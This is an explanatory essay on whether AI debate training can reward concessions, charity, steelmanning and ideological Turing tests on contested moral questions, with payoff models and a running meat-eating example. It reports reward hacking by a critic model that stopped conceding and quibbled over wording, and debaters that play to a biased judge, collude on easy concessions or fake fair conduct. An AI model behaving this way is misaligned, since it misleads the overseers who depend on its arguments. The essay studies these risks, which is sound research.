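# Rewarding concessions, charity and steelmanning in AI debates on ethical questions

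## What does it mean to reward an AI debater's conduct on a moral question?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question before a judge, who may be a person or another AI model. The judge's decision can then serve as the reward that trains both systems. Researchers study debate as a way to supervise AI on questions the supervisor could not settle alone, though most of their experiments use questions whose answers somebody already knows.

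Moral questions are harder because informed people disagree about many of them and no answer key exists. One proposal is to reward debaters for how they argue, for example when they admit a good objection or describe the other side's view in terms that side would accept.

### The debate game

The procedure comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. Each debater then receives a zero-sum reward, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. One side's gain equals the other's loss, so neither debater can gain by helping the other.

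In their example, Alice proposes a holiday in Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge likes Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind, without ever covering beaches, prices or the length of the flight. A debate follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. The hope is that two strong opponents will pick the path that matters most, so that its result is evidence about the rest of the tree.

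Debaters would learn by self-play, in which copies of one model argue both sides of many debates. After each debate, the training algorithm makes the winner's moves more likely, so the model's opponent improves along with it. Go and chess programs had already become very strong this way. Human judges are slow and expensive, so in practice a separate model would learn to predict their verdicts and would judge most of the debates, as Irving explained in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). After training, a user could take the model's opening answer without holding a debate, on the theory that training against an opponent teaches the model to open with an answer that survives attack.

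The case for debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep each new statement consistent with the previous ones and with whatever the judge can look up, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical matter and tested it in a toy experiment. Two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when given six pixels chosen by the debaters.

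Experiments with language models have since had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not rise when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, and weaker language models acting as judges mostly did not benefit from debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate on code and logic problems helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They warn against assuming that the result carries over to fuzzier subjects.

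### What the hope loses on a moral question

Each of those percentages comes from checking verdicts against answers the experimenters already had. Informed people disagree about contested moral questions such as "Is it wrong to eat meat?", so there is no agreed answer to check a verdict against. Suppose debater A says yes, debater B says no, and judges side with B in seven debates out of ten. B's position may be the better one, or the judges may favor it because they like eating meat.

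Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people want debate for problems that have no other source of truth, which means nobody can measure whether debate got the answer right. They proposed starting in domains where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not, then working up to questions of value. This leaves open whether success in the first domains predicts success on questions of value. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reports a similar point from Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute. She observed that the first encouraging results with language models came from test questions with clearly right or wrong answers.

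The lack of an answer key would matter less if the judge were trustworthy. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier that removes biases and adds reasoning power when the judge is strong, but may amplify biases when the judge is weak. A debater trained on the verdicts of people who would rather not give up meat has an incentive to offer them comfortable arguments. The original proposal had already questioned whether people can be argued out of moral sentiments that were wrong from the start, and left the question to future experiments.

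Lying is also harder to define on a moral question. On a factual question, an experimenter can count the debater who defends the false answer as the liar, but sincere people defend both answers to the meat question. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, therefore defined lying by what the debater believes. They put subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, to four language models, five times each and again in paraphrase, and kept the 145 that each model answered consistently. They treated the consistent answer as the model's belief, which is a generous but workable interpretation.

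In these experiments, models that were told about a judge whose described character conflicted with their own answer tended to choose the side the judge would like. They won more often when defending the answer they had given beforehand. But when another model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it rated the arguments *against* the debater's own answer as better, especially for clarity and relevance. Language models did all the judging, so this finding may not hold for people. Still, a trainer who used those ratings to reward argument quality would have given higher rewards, on average, for the side the model did not hold.

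Some moral questions do allow a partial check, which can show that a verdict is unreliable but not that it is right. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving gives the example of two identical résumés, one under a name that sounds white and the other under a name that sounds black. We may not know whether either applicant deserves an interview, but we are confident that the name should make no difference, so if a debater wins by playing on the name, the procedure is faulty. The meat question also allows such checks. For instance, the verdict should not depend on who speaks last. In the 2025 experiments, debates favoured the second speaker when that speaker could answer the first within the same round.

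### Paying for the verdict and paying for conduct

Under a verdict-based reward, a debater's pay depends only on which side the judge ends up favouring. Write $v = 1$ if the judge sides with A and $v = -1$ if the judge sides with B. Then A receives $v$ and B receives $-v$, and that is all. A conduct-based criterion is a scoring rule that depends on how a debater argues, whichever side the judge favours. If $c_A$ is A's conduct score and $\lambda$ is the weight that the trainer gives to conduct, a mixed reward for A is

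$$r_A = v + \lambda c_A.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is the 2018 game. With a large $\lambda$, a debater may get more reward for losing with good conduct than for winning with bad conduct.

There are several candidates for what $c_A$ should measure. A concession is an explicit admission that an opponent's point is correct and counts against one's own case. Charity means reading an opponent's words in their most reasonable sense. Steelmanning means building and answering the strongest version of an opposing argument, even if the opponent did not give it. In the ideological Turing test (ITT), a debater states a view it rejects and passes if people who hold that view accept the statement as they would one of their own. These criteria overlap, but a debater can meet one without meeting another.

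Irving and colleagues addressed conduct in their 2018 proposal. They wanted judges to punish misleading statements once the opponent had exposed them, and to reward a debater who admitted ignorance and could defend the admission. They also saw that debates would be useless if pleading ignorance always won, and rewarding concessions raises much the same problem.

But the same paper leaves little room for changing one's mind. Suppose Alice, faced with Bob's case for Bali, drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii. She should lose, the paper holds, since Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this is unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk. Their reason is that they have in mind the end of training, when both debaters already use the best arguments available and have nothing to learn. They also want a judge to treat a flaw in any one of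 an opponent's arguments as sufficient, even where the opponent gave several. That suits a proof. It suits a moral case less well, because such a case often adds up considerations none of which is decisive, and the loss of one may leave the rest standing. (For arguments that combine weak pieces of evidence, the paper suggests that debaters state their confidence in each.)

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a training experiment with a pure win-or-lose reward. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI model supplies the feedback. In the experiment, one model solves problems and a second model, the critic, attacks the solutions before a judge. The critic's reward is one minus the solver's. The critic conceded often early in training but rarely by late training, even though its standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. A different prompt that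 spelled out the incentives led to the same behaviour, with the critic finding real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbling over the wording of the problems. However, a critic that confirms a correct solution concedes the whole debate, whereas a debater on a moral question can often grant a point and keep most of its case.

Adding conduct scores to the reward makes the two debaters' rewards sum to $\lambda(c_A + c_B)$, so the game is no longer zero-sum and both debaters can gain by making easy concessions to each other. Irving and colleagues saw a similar risk when they considered rewarding both debaters for honest behaviour. They rejected the idea because nobody had a definition of honesty to put into the reward, and the debaters might collude on false statements that sounded consistent. Rewarding A for the difference $c_A - c_B$, and B for the reverse, would make the game zero-sum again,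 but each debater would then also gain by making the other look unfair.

### What a judge can check

A conduct score is worth having only if someone can award it without first deciding whether eating meat is wrong. How far that is possible depends on the parts of the argument. Suppose A argues that it is wrong to kill animals for food when one can eat without killing them, and that most people in rich countries can do so by living on plants. A concludes that it is wrong for most people in rich countries to eat meat. B objects that growing crops also kills animals, because ploughs and harvesters crush them and farmers poison the ones that eat the crop.

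B's objection is sound, meaning that it weakens the argument it is aimed at, whether or not the judge notices. A claimed that people who live on plants eat without killing animals, which is false. But B has not shown that eating meat is permissible. A conclusion can still hold on other grounds after a sound objection, so it matters how much a debater concedes as well as whether it concedes.

Much of this exchange can be checked. Whether harvesting kills field animals, and roughly how many, is a question of fact, even if the figures are poor. Quotations are easier to check. If B claims that A called all farming murder, the judge can read the transcript to see whether A did.

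A machine can sometimes check the logic of a moral question. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, took moral dilemmas from classic novels and had a language model write each one in formal logic, as a description of the situation and two duties. A solver then tested whether the situation allowed each duty separately but ruled out both together. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The solver could establish that the two duties conflict as encoded, but not that anyone really has them.

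Consistency with earlier commitments can also be checked, and the 2018 digit experiment suggests that doing so is worthwhile. The honest program won 88.9% of the six-pixel games when the lying program had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could adapt its story as it went along. A debater who concedes a point also departs from what it said before, but does so openly, so a scoring rule has to distinguish an announced revision from an unannounced one.

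The remaining disagreement is about basic moral premises, such as whether a hen's death matters in itself, or whether killing an animal on purpose is worse than killing one by accident while harvesting wheat. A judge can test what follows from such a premise. If A holds that every animal's death counts equally, A has to account for the mice killed in the wheat field. But applying a premise consistently doesn't show that it is true, and B may be just as consistent. In this respect, a basic moral premise can resemble Irving and Askell's example of a coin flip that the judge never saw, which they say is useless to debate because the judge has nothing to check.

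A can respond to the point about crops in three ways. It can deny that farming them kills animals, which may work on a judge who knows little about farming. It can ignore the point and go back to describing slaughterhouses, which may also work in a short debate. Or it can concede that growing crops kills animals and say how far this changes its case. A would then have to argue that a plant diet kills fewer animals. It helps A that farmed animals mostly eat crops themselves, but that doesn't apply to cattle raised wholly on grass, and there A would need figures it has not given.

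That last reply gives the judge more information than the other two, and it leaves A with a narrower claim that B can then test. But A could easily copy its form by calling the objection excellent, thanking B for raising it, and then repeating the same argument as before. Does rewarding A for conceding the point and weighing it make moral argument more honest, or only make it sound more honest?

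## How do charity, steelmanning and passing an ideological Turing test differ?

Suppose A argues that it is wrong to kill animals for food, and B replies that "people have always eaten meat". Taken literally, this reply is weak, because people have also fought wars for thousands of years and that doesn't make war permissible. A could say so and move on, but a trainer who wants A to treat B fairly has to decide what A should do instead. Charity, steelmanning and the ideological Turing test lead to different answers because people developed them for different purposes.

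### Charity as a way of understanding speakers

The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in 1959, while asking how we can tell whom a speaker means by a name. He imagined a man called Charles who says that "Caesar" conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, overused the Latin ablative absolute, and married Boadicea. Wilson's rule is to pick the individual who makes the largest number of these statements true. Julius Caesar makes four of the five true, while Boadicea's real husband makes only the last one true. By this rule, Charles means Julius Caesar and is wrong about whom Caesar married.

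W. V. Quine applied the idea to whole languages in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. If a translation has the speakers saying something absurd, the translation is more likely to be wrong than the speakers. Donald Davidson then made charity a condition of understanding anyone at all. As Lewiński explains in *The Paradox of Charity* (2012), Davidson was trying to solve a circular problem, because we need to know what people believe to work out what their sentences mean, and vice versa. Davidson assumes that speakers are mostly right and works out what their sentences mean from there. If Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him, and not otherwise, we can take the sentence to mean that it is raining. People can still disagree, but in Davidson's view only if they agree on enough to be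 talking about the same thing.

Richard Grandy proposed a rival to the principle of charity, the principle of humanity, in 1973. He held that we should assume a speaker's beliefs and desires connect with each other and with the world much as ours do. We should therefore credit speakers with the beliefs we would have had in their place, including false ones. Suppose a shopper sees a picture of hens on grass on her egg carton and says that the hens who laid her eggs live outdoors, when in fact they live in cages. An interpreter who wanted to make as many of her statements true as possible might look for some unusual sense of "outdoors". An interpreter following Grandy would conclude that she is using the word in its usual sense and that the carton misled her.

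The difference matters on moral questions. If A thinks that eating meat is wrong and interprets B's statements so that they are true by A's own standards, A will read B's view as closer to A's than it is. *The Dialectical Principle of Charity* (Pruś and Sikora, 2023) criticises Davidson's version of the principle partly because it uses the interpreter's own view as the standard of truth.

Debaters who share a language need charity to interpret vague or incomplete remarks, not to work out what "meat" means. Argumentation theorists, who study how people reason with each other, took up this sense of charity in the 1970s. In his 1976 textbook, Michael Scriven told students to make the best possible interpretation of a passage, even if they had to reword it slightly to get what a sensible person would more likely have meant. He thought this was fair and prudent, because an opponent can easily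 repair a weak version and the critic then has to start again. Ralph Johnson objected that Scriven had critics building the argument themselves: "This is not charity; it is welfare!" Trudy Govier preferred a moderate charity, in which we presume that other people are trying to give good reasons for things they believe. Only part of that presumption carries over to AI debate, because a trainer may have told B to defend a side it doesn't believe.

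### Rapoport's rules and the steelman

Anatol Rapoport, who worked on game theory and the psychology of conflict, wanted debates in which people might change their minds. In the early 1960s he recommended that debaters state the opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction, an exercise he took from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. He also recommended that they find the circumstances in which that position is valid and look for what they and the opponent have in common.

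The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this into four steps in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), and called them Rapoport's rules:

1. Restate the opponent's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the opponent thanks you and wishes they had put it that way.
2. List the points on which you agree, especially if most people would not.
3. Mention anything you have learned from the opponent.
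4. Only then say anything critical.

An opponent who offers those thanks accepts the restatement as their own view and prefers it to what they said. So the restatement in the opening step is both faithful and improved, and the opponent decides how much improvement is acceptable. This check fails in AI debate under a zero-sum reward, because B loses by admitting that A has been fair.

The 1970 textbook that made Rapoport's approach popular recommended it for two people trying to understand each other, not for an advocate trying to win over a jury. A debater in front of a judge is in the advocate's position. It can list agreements and thank its opponent for a lesson only to win over the judge. Rogers thought that understanding had to be genuine to affect the other person, but feigned understanding may still influence a judge.

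Steelmanning does not require the opponent's approval. The word is a play on "straw man", a weaker version of an opponent's argument than the one they gave. The idea is older than the word. Steven Kaas wrote in 2008 that people who want to be on the right side of a dispute will refute their opponents' arguments, while people who want to produce truth will fix those arguments for them (quoted in Zack M. Davis, *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, 2024).

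### Caplan's test

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in a blog post on Econlib (2011). A person passes by stating opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents". In an ordinary Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Caplan, a libertarian, was responding to the liberal economist Paul Krugman, who had claimed in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think, while conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. Caplan doubted this and proposed to test it. He would enter a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science, and liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

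Caplan also thought the test could provide evidence about whether a view is right. He argued that a position is less likely to be right if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be right if learning to explain it leads almost automatically to accepting it. He acknowledged that this evidence was imperfect, especially for unusual views. It is weaker still on moral questions, where someone may understand a view perfectly and reject it because they start from a different premise.

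The people who hold a view vote on who passes the test, so a candidate can fail by not sounding like them. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), the libertarian legal scholar Ilya Somin attributed his poor showing when posing as a liberal partly to leaving out the aggressive rhetoric.

### One remark rewritten three ways

If A is charitable, it looks for a reasonable meaning that stays close to B's words. A might write: "B may mean that meals people have shared for generations bring families and communities together, and that we should not give up such a tradition lightly." This reading explains the word "always", but it is still a guess, since B could have meant that human bodies are adapted to eating meat.

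If A steelmans, it looks for the best case for B's side: "Well-kept farm animals have good lives, and they would not have those lives if nobody ate meat, because farmers would not breed them." This argument does not depend on how long people have eaten meat, and it defends less than B may want, since it covers only animals that live well. A can answer that giving an animal a good life does not entitle anyone to end it. That answer takes more argument than the comparison with war, and the judge learns more from it.

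To pass an ITT, A writes as a meat-eater might: "I like the taste, and I'd worry about getting enough iron without it. My mother cooked it, my children eat it, and I've never seen much reason to change." Many meat-eaters would accept this as their own view, though few would offer it as proof that eating meat is right.

A trainer who rewarded only one of these criteria would pay for the rewrites roughly as follows.

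| A's rewrite | Reward for charity | Reward for steelmanning | Reward for passing an ITT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared traditions have worth | Full | Low, because B's side has stronger arguments | Partial, because some meat-eaters give this reason |
| Well-kept animals have good lives | None, because B's words do not bear this sense | Full | Low, unless the holders on the panel argue this way |
| Taste, health, family and habit | Low, because B mentioned only custom | Low, because taste and habit justify little | Full |

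Charity concerns a remark, steelmanning concerns a position, and the ideological Turing test (ITT) concerns the people who hold that position. When a vegetarian talks with a meat-eater, the meat-eater makes the remarks, defends the position and holds the view. In an AI debate, debater B makes the remarks and defends eating meat, but the people who hold that view are outside the debate. B's approval of debater A's account of the view would tell the judge little about meat-eaters, so an ITT needs real meat-eaters to assess it. The choice of meat-eaters also matters. Some philosophers defend eating meat on the ground that farm animals can have good lives, and a panel of them might accept a steelman that other meat-eaters wouldn't recognise as their own view.

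The criteria also differ in how they affect A's chances of winning. Giving a strong argument for B's side makes A's case harder to win. Accurately describing why people hold B's view may make it easier, because many people's reasons don't stand up well in debate. In *Don't Feed the Trolls* (2014), the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey describe a tactic they call the weak man, in which a critic refutes the weakest of an opponent's real arguments and implies that the rest are no better. In their example, someone defends eating local food because it needs less fertiliser, travels less far and supports local farms. The critic shows that the fuel savings are tiny and calls the whole movement ludicrous. A could do the same with reasons such as taste and habit, and would earn a higher ITT score for describing them accurately.

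### The dispute over steelmanning

Writers on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, and the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, have argued for years about which of these norms people should follow. Rob Bensinger's *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022) collects the case against steelmanning. He thinks what a person believes is a question of fact, but people who steelman or read charitably tend to treat it as a matter of awarding points fairly. He argues that when they replace a mistaken belief with a better one, neither side notices the mistake. He wants people to try to pass each other's ideological Turing test (ITT), by which he means describing each other's beliefs and reasoning correctly, whether or not they can imitate each other's jargon or way of speaking.

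Bensinger quotes two people whose views others had steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, found that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resembled his views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, thought steelmanning was useful mainly for someone who has seen only a poor version of an idea, such as a media report, and wants to know whether a better one exists. He allowed two uses in conversation. A person can offer a steelman to show the other side what their own assumptions are. They can also reject an argument for a claim but grant the claim for a different reason, and ask whether that is enough to move on. The other person may say no, because the original argument matters for what comes next. B could easily say no for this reason. If A grants that eating some meat is permissible because well-kept animals have good lives, B may object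 that its argument from tradition was meant to cover all the meat people eat, including factory-farmed meat.

Bensinger thinks charity is worse than steelmanning because its meaning is unclear. Some people use the word to mean being friendly, some to mean finding out what a person really thinks, and some to mean improving the argument. He also observes that people can dismiss almost any criticism by calling it uncharitable, without saying what the better reading would be. A judge who penalised uncharitable readings would give B a reason to make vague remarks and then complain about how A interpreted them. Bensinger does see a benefit in the ambiguity, because it lets people drop a false view with little embarrassment by saying they meant the better version all along. That may be kind to a person, but a judge tracking B's commitments needs to know when B has changed its claim.

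Davis thinks Bensinger has the two norms the wrong way round. An ITT measures how well you can model someone else's model of the world, and Davis usually cares more about the world. He couldn't pass as a believer in Islam or extrasensory perception, and he doesn't think he has to before he can doubt either. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass his ITT before telling him what is wrong with his ideas, because he would hear about fewer of his mistakes. He thinks anyone who wants the truth would steelman anyway. If a criticism of your idea is flawed but a repaired version would expose a real problem, you want to see the repaired version. He compares this to programmers, who often modify a colleague's suggestion before accepting it and have no special name for that.

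Davis's argument depends on both people wanting the truth. He would use the ITT on someone who keeps attacking straw men, or whom he suspects of wanting something other than the truth, such as winning. A debater rewarded according to the verdict has an incentive to win, so by Davis's reasoning an ITT is more useful in AI debate than in the conversations he has in mind. Steelmanning also stops being natural there. A debater that gains only by winning has no reason to repair its opponent's case, so a trainer who wants steelmanning will have to reward it.

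The usual definition of a steelman, the strongest version of an argument, doesn't specify who decides which version is strongest. *In favor of steelmanning* (2023), which appeared on both forums, says that the person doing the steelmanning decides, since the purpose is to improve their own understanding. Suppose a friend notices that you are sad and tells you to get a dog, because dogs are joyful and make the house feel less empty. You don't much like dogs, but the point about the empty house makes you realise that you should get a cat. You have learned something from the argument by ignoring most of it. The post compares a steelman to fan fiction of another person's idea, and advises people to say clearly when they are offering one.

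That defence works for someone thinking alone. In a debate, the judge has to decide whether A's version is strong, and A has a reason to offer one that only looks strong. A commenter on the post describes a related technique of fixing the holes in a bad argument one by one and showing that it still fails after each fix. The commenter finds this powerful but warns that the fixes have to be real.

Bensinger and his critics agree more than their titles suggest. Bensinger accepts that steelmen help people think of new possibilities, and he mainly objects to passing them off as someone's view. Davis accepts that some people who think they are steelmanning make the argument worse, and that an ideological Turing test is the remedy. Both could accept a debate in which A writes separately "B's remark probably means this", "the best argument for B's side is this" and "most meat-eaters would say this".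 Writing all three takes space, though, and debates usually have a length limit.

### Improving one side at the other's expense

Judges also interpret what debaters say, and a judge who improves one debater's argument may harm the other debater. Lewiński calls this the paradox of charity. Suppose A answers B's remark by pointing out that people have always fought wars. That is a good answer if B was claiming that an old practice must be permissible, but it misses the point and seems unfair if B was claiming that shared meals hold communities together. The judge cannot give both debaters the benefit of the doubt, so the choice of reading decides part of the debate.

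Lewiński would allow charity only where the context leaves a doubt that nobody can resolve, and only towards one party, which is the defender of a claim in some contexts and the critic in others. This rule is hard to apply to AI debate because each debater defends one answer and attacks another. The judge could more simply ask a debater what it meant by an ambiguous statement, provided that the debater answers before seeing which reading would help it most.

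Improving an argument further can do more damage. Aikin and Casey use the term "iron man" for a poor argument that someone has replaced with a better one, often for the sake of an audience. They think this is sometimes right, as when a teacher turns a student's clumsy objection into a serious one. But they also describe a television interview in which Lesley Stahl correctly told Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in the US House of Representatives, that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes, and Cantor denied it. A blogger defended Cantor by pointing out that the top rate of income tax had fallen from 70 percent to 28 percent under Reagan. That claim is more defensible than Cantor's, but by substituting it for his and then accusing Stahl of dishonesty, the blogger turned her argument into a straw man.

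The same thing would happen to A if the judge decided that B must have been thinking of well-kept animals. A's comparison with war would then look like a failure to engage, although it addressed what B wrote. Aikin and Casey count this misrepresentation of earlier critics as one sign that an iron man is fallacious. They give three others: the improved argument is unlikely to be relevant or successful, the improvement takes time that other issues need more, and it encourages people to keep arguing badly. The last matters a good deal in training, because B has little incentive to write better arguments if judges always repair them. In a later version of the paper, *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (2016), they use the distinction between good and bad iron-manning to mark the limits of open-mindedness.

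Katharina Stevens, in *Charity for Moral Reasons?* (2021), defends a version of charity that is meant to avoid this problem. She thinks we should assume that other people have adequate reasons from their own point of view, and that their point of view has some merit. We then look for the reasons they are offering rather than the ones we would offer in their place. She argues on moral grounds that if we draw someone into an argument and make no real effort to understand her, we treat her as less than an equal, which is humiliating. We can also deny her a say in a decision that affects her.

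Stevens takes seriously Govier's worry that an overly charitable interpreter will read her own opinions into what other people say. The good-lives argument may be an example. It would appeal to a debater that judges everything by how much well-being it produces, but a meat-eater who values tradition may not recognise it as their own. Stevens recommends offering an interpretation openly and inviting the other person to correct it.

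Stevens's argument gives only limited support to charity in AI debate. Lewiński holds that in a contest each side is responsible for its own case, and that asking debaters to help their opponents weakens the competition that is supposed to expose bad arguments. Stevens grants much of this, and thinks people who have agreed to argue as opponents may owe each other only enough charity to avoid implausible readings. One of her reasons for reading charitably instead of asking what someone means is that many people cannot express their reasons any better than they have. That hardly applies when B is a copy of the same model as A. It is also unclear whether one AI debater can humiliate another. But meat-eaters are people, and A can misrepresent them. If a verdict will affect how a school or a government treats them, the argument about having a say applies to them even though they are not in the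 debate.

### What the judge wants to know

The criterion a trainer should reward depends on the purpose of the debate. If the judge wants to decide whether it is wrong to eat meat, the steelman is the most useful of the three rewrites. Some people eat meat out of habit, but that has little bearing on whether it is wrong. Karnofsky's complaint that steelmen don't resemble his views matters much less here, because the judge doesn't need to know what anyone believes.

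A might still build an impressive argument around a flaw that it already knows how to expose. B's next turn gives the judge some evidence of whether A has done this. B wants to win, so if it stops talking about history and starts arguing from the good lives of farm animals, A's version was probably a real improvement. If B ignores A's version, the judge learns less, because B may not want A to get the credit.

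Passing an ITT can also help with the decision by bringing in reasons A would not have thought of. A commenter on Davis's post asks how anyone can steelman ideas they don't understand. A can produce the good-lives argument without knowing why anybody eats meat, so a debater doesn't strictly need to understand the people who hold a view to find a good argument for it. But a debater that looks only for arguments it finds strong may dismiss the value of a family tradition before the judge can consider it.

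Sometimes the judge wants to understand the disagreement instead. Suppose a school is thinking of taking meat off its lunch menu and wants to know how parents will react. If A reports the good-lives argument, the school may offer free-range chicken as a compromise, and then find that the parents were worried about iron or the price of the meals. The ITT is the right test here because the school needs to know the parents' actual reasons, even if A can think of better ones. The objections of Bensinger, Govier, and Aikin and Casey apply in full to this case.

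Charity has a smaller role for both purposes, because A has to answer what B wrote before it can usefully go further. A trainer could penalise readings that B's words don't support, without giving extra reward for generous ones. If B complained that A had been uncharitable, B would have to say what it had meant, and the judge could check that against the transcript.

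## When does it pay a debater to concede?

Some experiments on AI debate forbid the debaters to concede. When Carro and colleagues tested debate on human judges in 2026, they gave each debater one of two opposing statements and told it, "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement." They repeated the rule in the prompt for every round.

Taken literally, the rule stops a debater from giving up its side but lets it grant a point. The rest of the 2026 prompt made granting points harder by requiring debaters to counter their opponent's criticisms and to argue throughout from a general belief that went with their statement. For one pair of statements, about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, the debater defending the false one had to argue as if supersonic aircraft had never existed, so it could not grant that there was a market for them, whatever evidence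 its opponent produced.

Carro and colleagues had a practical reason for this. Developers train these models to be truthful, so two of them may drift towards the same position and differ only in wording, which leaves the judge nothing to decide. Debate still made the human judges more accurate, so people can learn from a debate in which neither side gives way, at least when one side is defending a falsehood. No judge read a debate in which the debaters were free to concede, so we can't tell what concessions would have added. On the meat question, both sides have sound objections, and a debater who isn't allowed to concede them has to deny or ignore them.

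Elasky and colleagues let one debater agree with the other, to avoid forcing a model to defend an answer it would not endorse. A proposer writes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic reads it and says whether it agrees. Neither can change position after that, and both can win or both can lose. When critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong solutions rather than inventing objections to right ones.

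Those endorsements can mislead the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared judges' performance when the critic was right and when it was wrong. With one pair of Alibaba's Qwen models, the judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it identified, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of that drop may occur because critics tend to go wrong on harder problems, but the researchers suspect that judges were largely accepting what the critic told them without checking it. If so, when a critic agrees too easily, the judge will tend to agree too.

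The critic in this design accepts or rejects a whole answer once, before the debate starts. On a moral question, a debater will more often need to concede a single point partway through and keep the rest of its case.

### What an honest verdict leaves unrewarded

Allowing debaters to concede doesn't give them a reason to do so. The most natural way to judge a debate is to read it and say honestly which side seems right. If a trainer uses that opinion as the reward, a debater gets credit for arguing better only if the improvement changes the judge's mind about the answer.

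Suppose the judge begins fairly sure that eating meat is permissible. If A denies that growing crops kills animals, the judge sides with B. If A concedes this and argues that a plant diet kills fewer, the judge learns more but still sides with B. A gets −1 either way, so it gains nothing by conceding. Similarly, if the judge leans towards A, B may gain nothing by exposing a false statement A makes about harvesters. The error doesn't show that eating meat is permissible, so a judge who gives an honest opinion about meat may still side with A. The problem is worst on familiar questions, where judges have heard the main arguments and seldom change their minds. It is also bad early in training, when debaters argue poorly and need a reward for each small improvement.

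A finer reward scale helps a little. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge model gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, so a slightly more convincing argument could earn slightly more. The scale may also help explain why the critic stopped conceding. Its quibbles about the wording of a problem rarely won a majority of the verdicts but occasionally won some, whereas a critic that confirmed a correct solution could expect almost none.

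Judges could instead punish mistakes directly, for instance by ruling against the first debater to say something false. Debaters would then do best to say very little, since an opponent might refute any claim they make. They would also avoid conceding, because if A says "you're right, crops do kill animals", A admits that its earlier claim was false. To get concessions, a trainer will probably have to reward them separately from the verdict.

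### How much credit a concession needs

The following payoff model is an illustration with invented numbers. B raises an objection of weight $w$, meaning A loses $w$ points with the judge if the objection stands. A can contest it or concede it. Contesting fails with probability $q$, in which case A loses $w$ points plus a further penalty of $p$ points for defending something indefensible. If contesting succeeds, A loses nothing. If A concedes, it always loses $w$ points but gains a credit of $c$ points.

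On average, contesting costs $q(w+p)$ and conceding costs $w-c$. Conceding pays when it costs less, which is when

$$c > (1-q)w - qp.$$

The right-hand side is the threshold the credit must exceed for A to concede. Let $w = 10$ and $p = 2$. B makes the sound objection that growing crops kills animals, and A expects to fail 60% of the time if it contests the point. The threshold is $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 2 = 2.8$. B also makes the unsound objection that nobody can stay healthy without meat, though many people do. A expects to fail only 20% of the time if it contests this point, so the threshold is $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 2 = 7.6$. If the trainer sets the credit at 5, A will concede the point about crops and contest the point about health.

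This works only because the judge can usually tell the two objections apart. If the judge couldn't, A might fail 40% of the time on each. Both thresholds would then be 5.2, so a flat credit (the same for every concession) would lead A to concede both objections or neither.

A biased judge is worse than a confused one. The probability $q$ depends on what the judge will accept, which may have little to do with which objections are sound. A judge who is convinced that people need meat but knows nothing about farming might reject A's answer about health 60% of the time and A's denial about crops only 20% of the time. This swaps the two thresholds, so a credit of 5 leads A to concede the unsound objection and contest the sound one.

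Flat credit has another weakness even when the judge is competent. The table varies the weight while holding the penalty at 2 and the chances of failure at 60% and 20%.

| Weight of the objection | Threshold if sound | Threshold if unsound | What a flat credit of 5 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 0 | Both concessions |
| 5 | 0.8 | 3.6 | Both concessions |
| 10 | 2.8 | 7.6 | Only the sound concession |
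| 20 | 6.8 | 15.6 | Neither |

If the threshold is negative, A would concede without any credit. At a weight of 0.5, the threshold for an unsound objection is 0, so any flat credit, however small, leads A to make a false concession. At a weight of 20, A contests even the sound objection. A debater trained this way concedes minor objections and contests the ones that matter most, which is roughly the opposite of what the judge needs.

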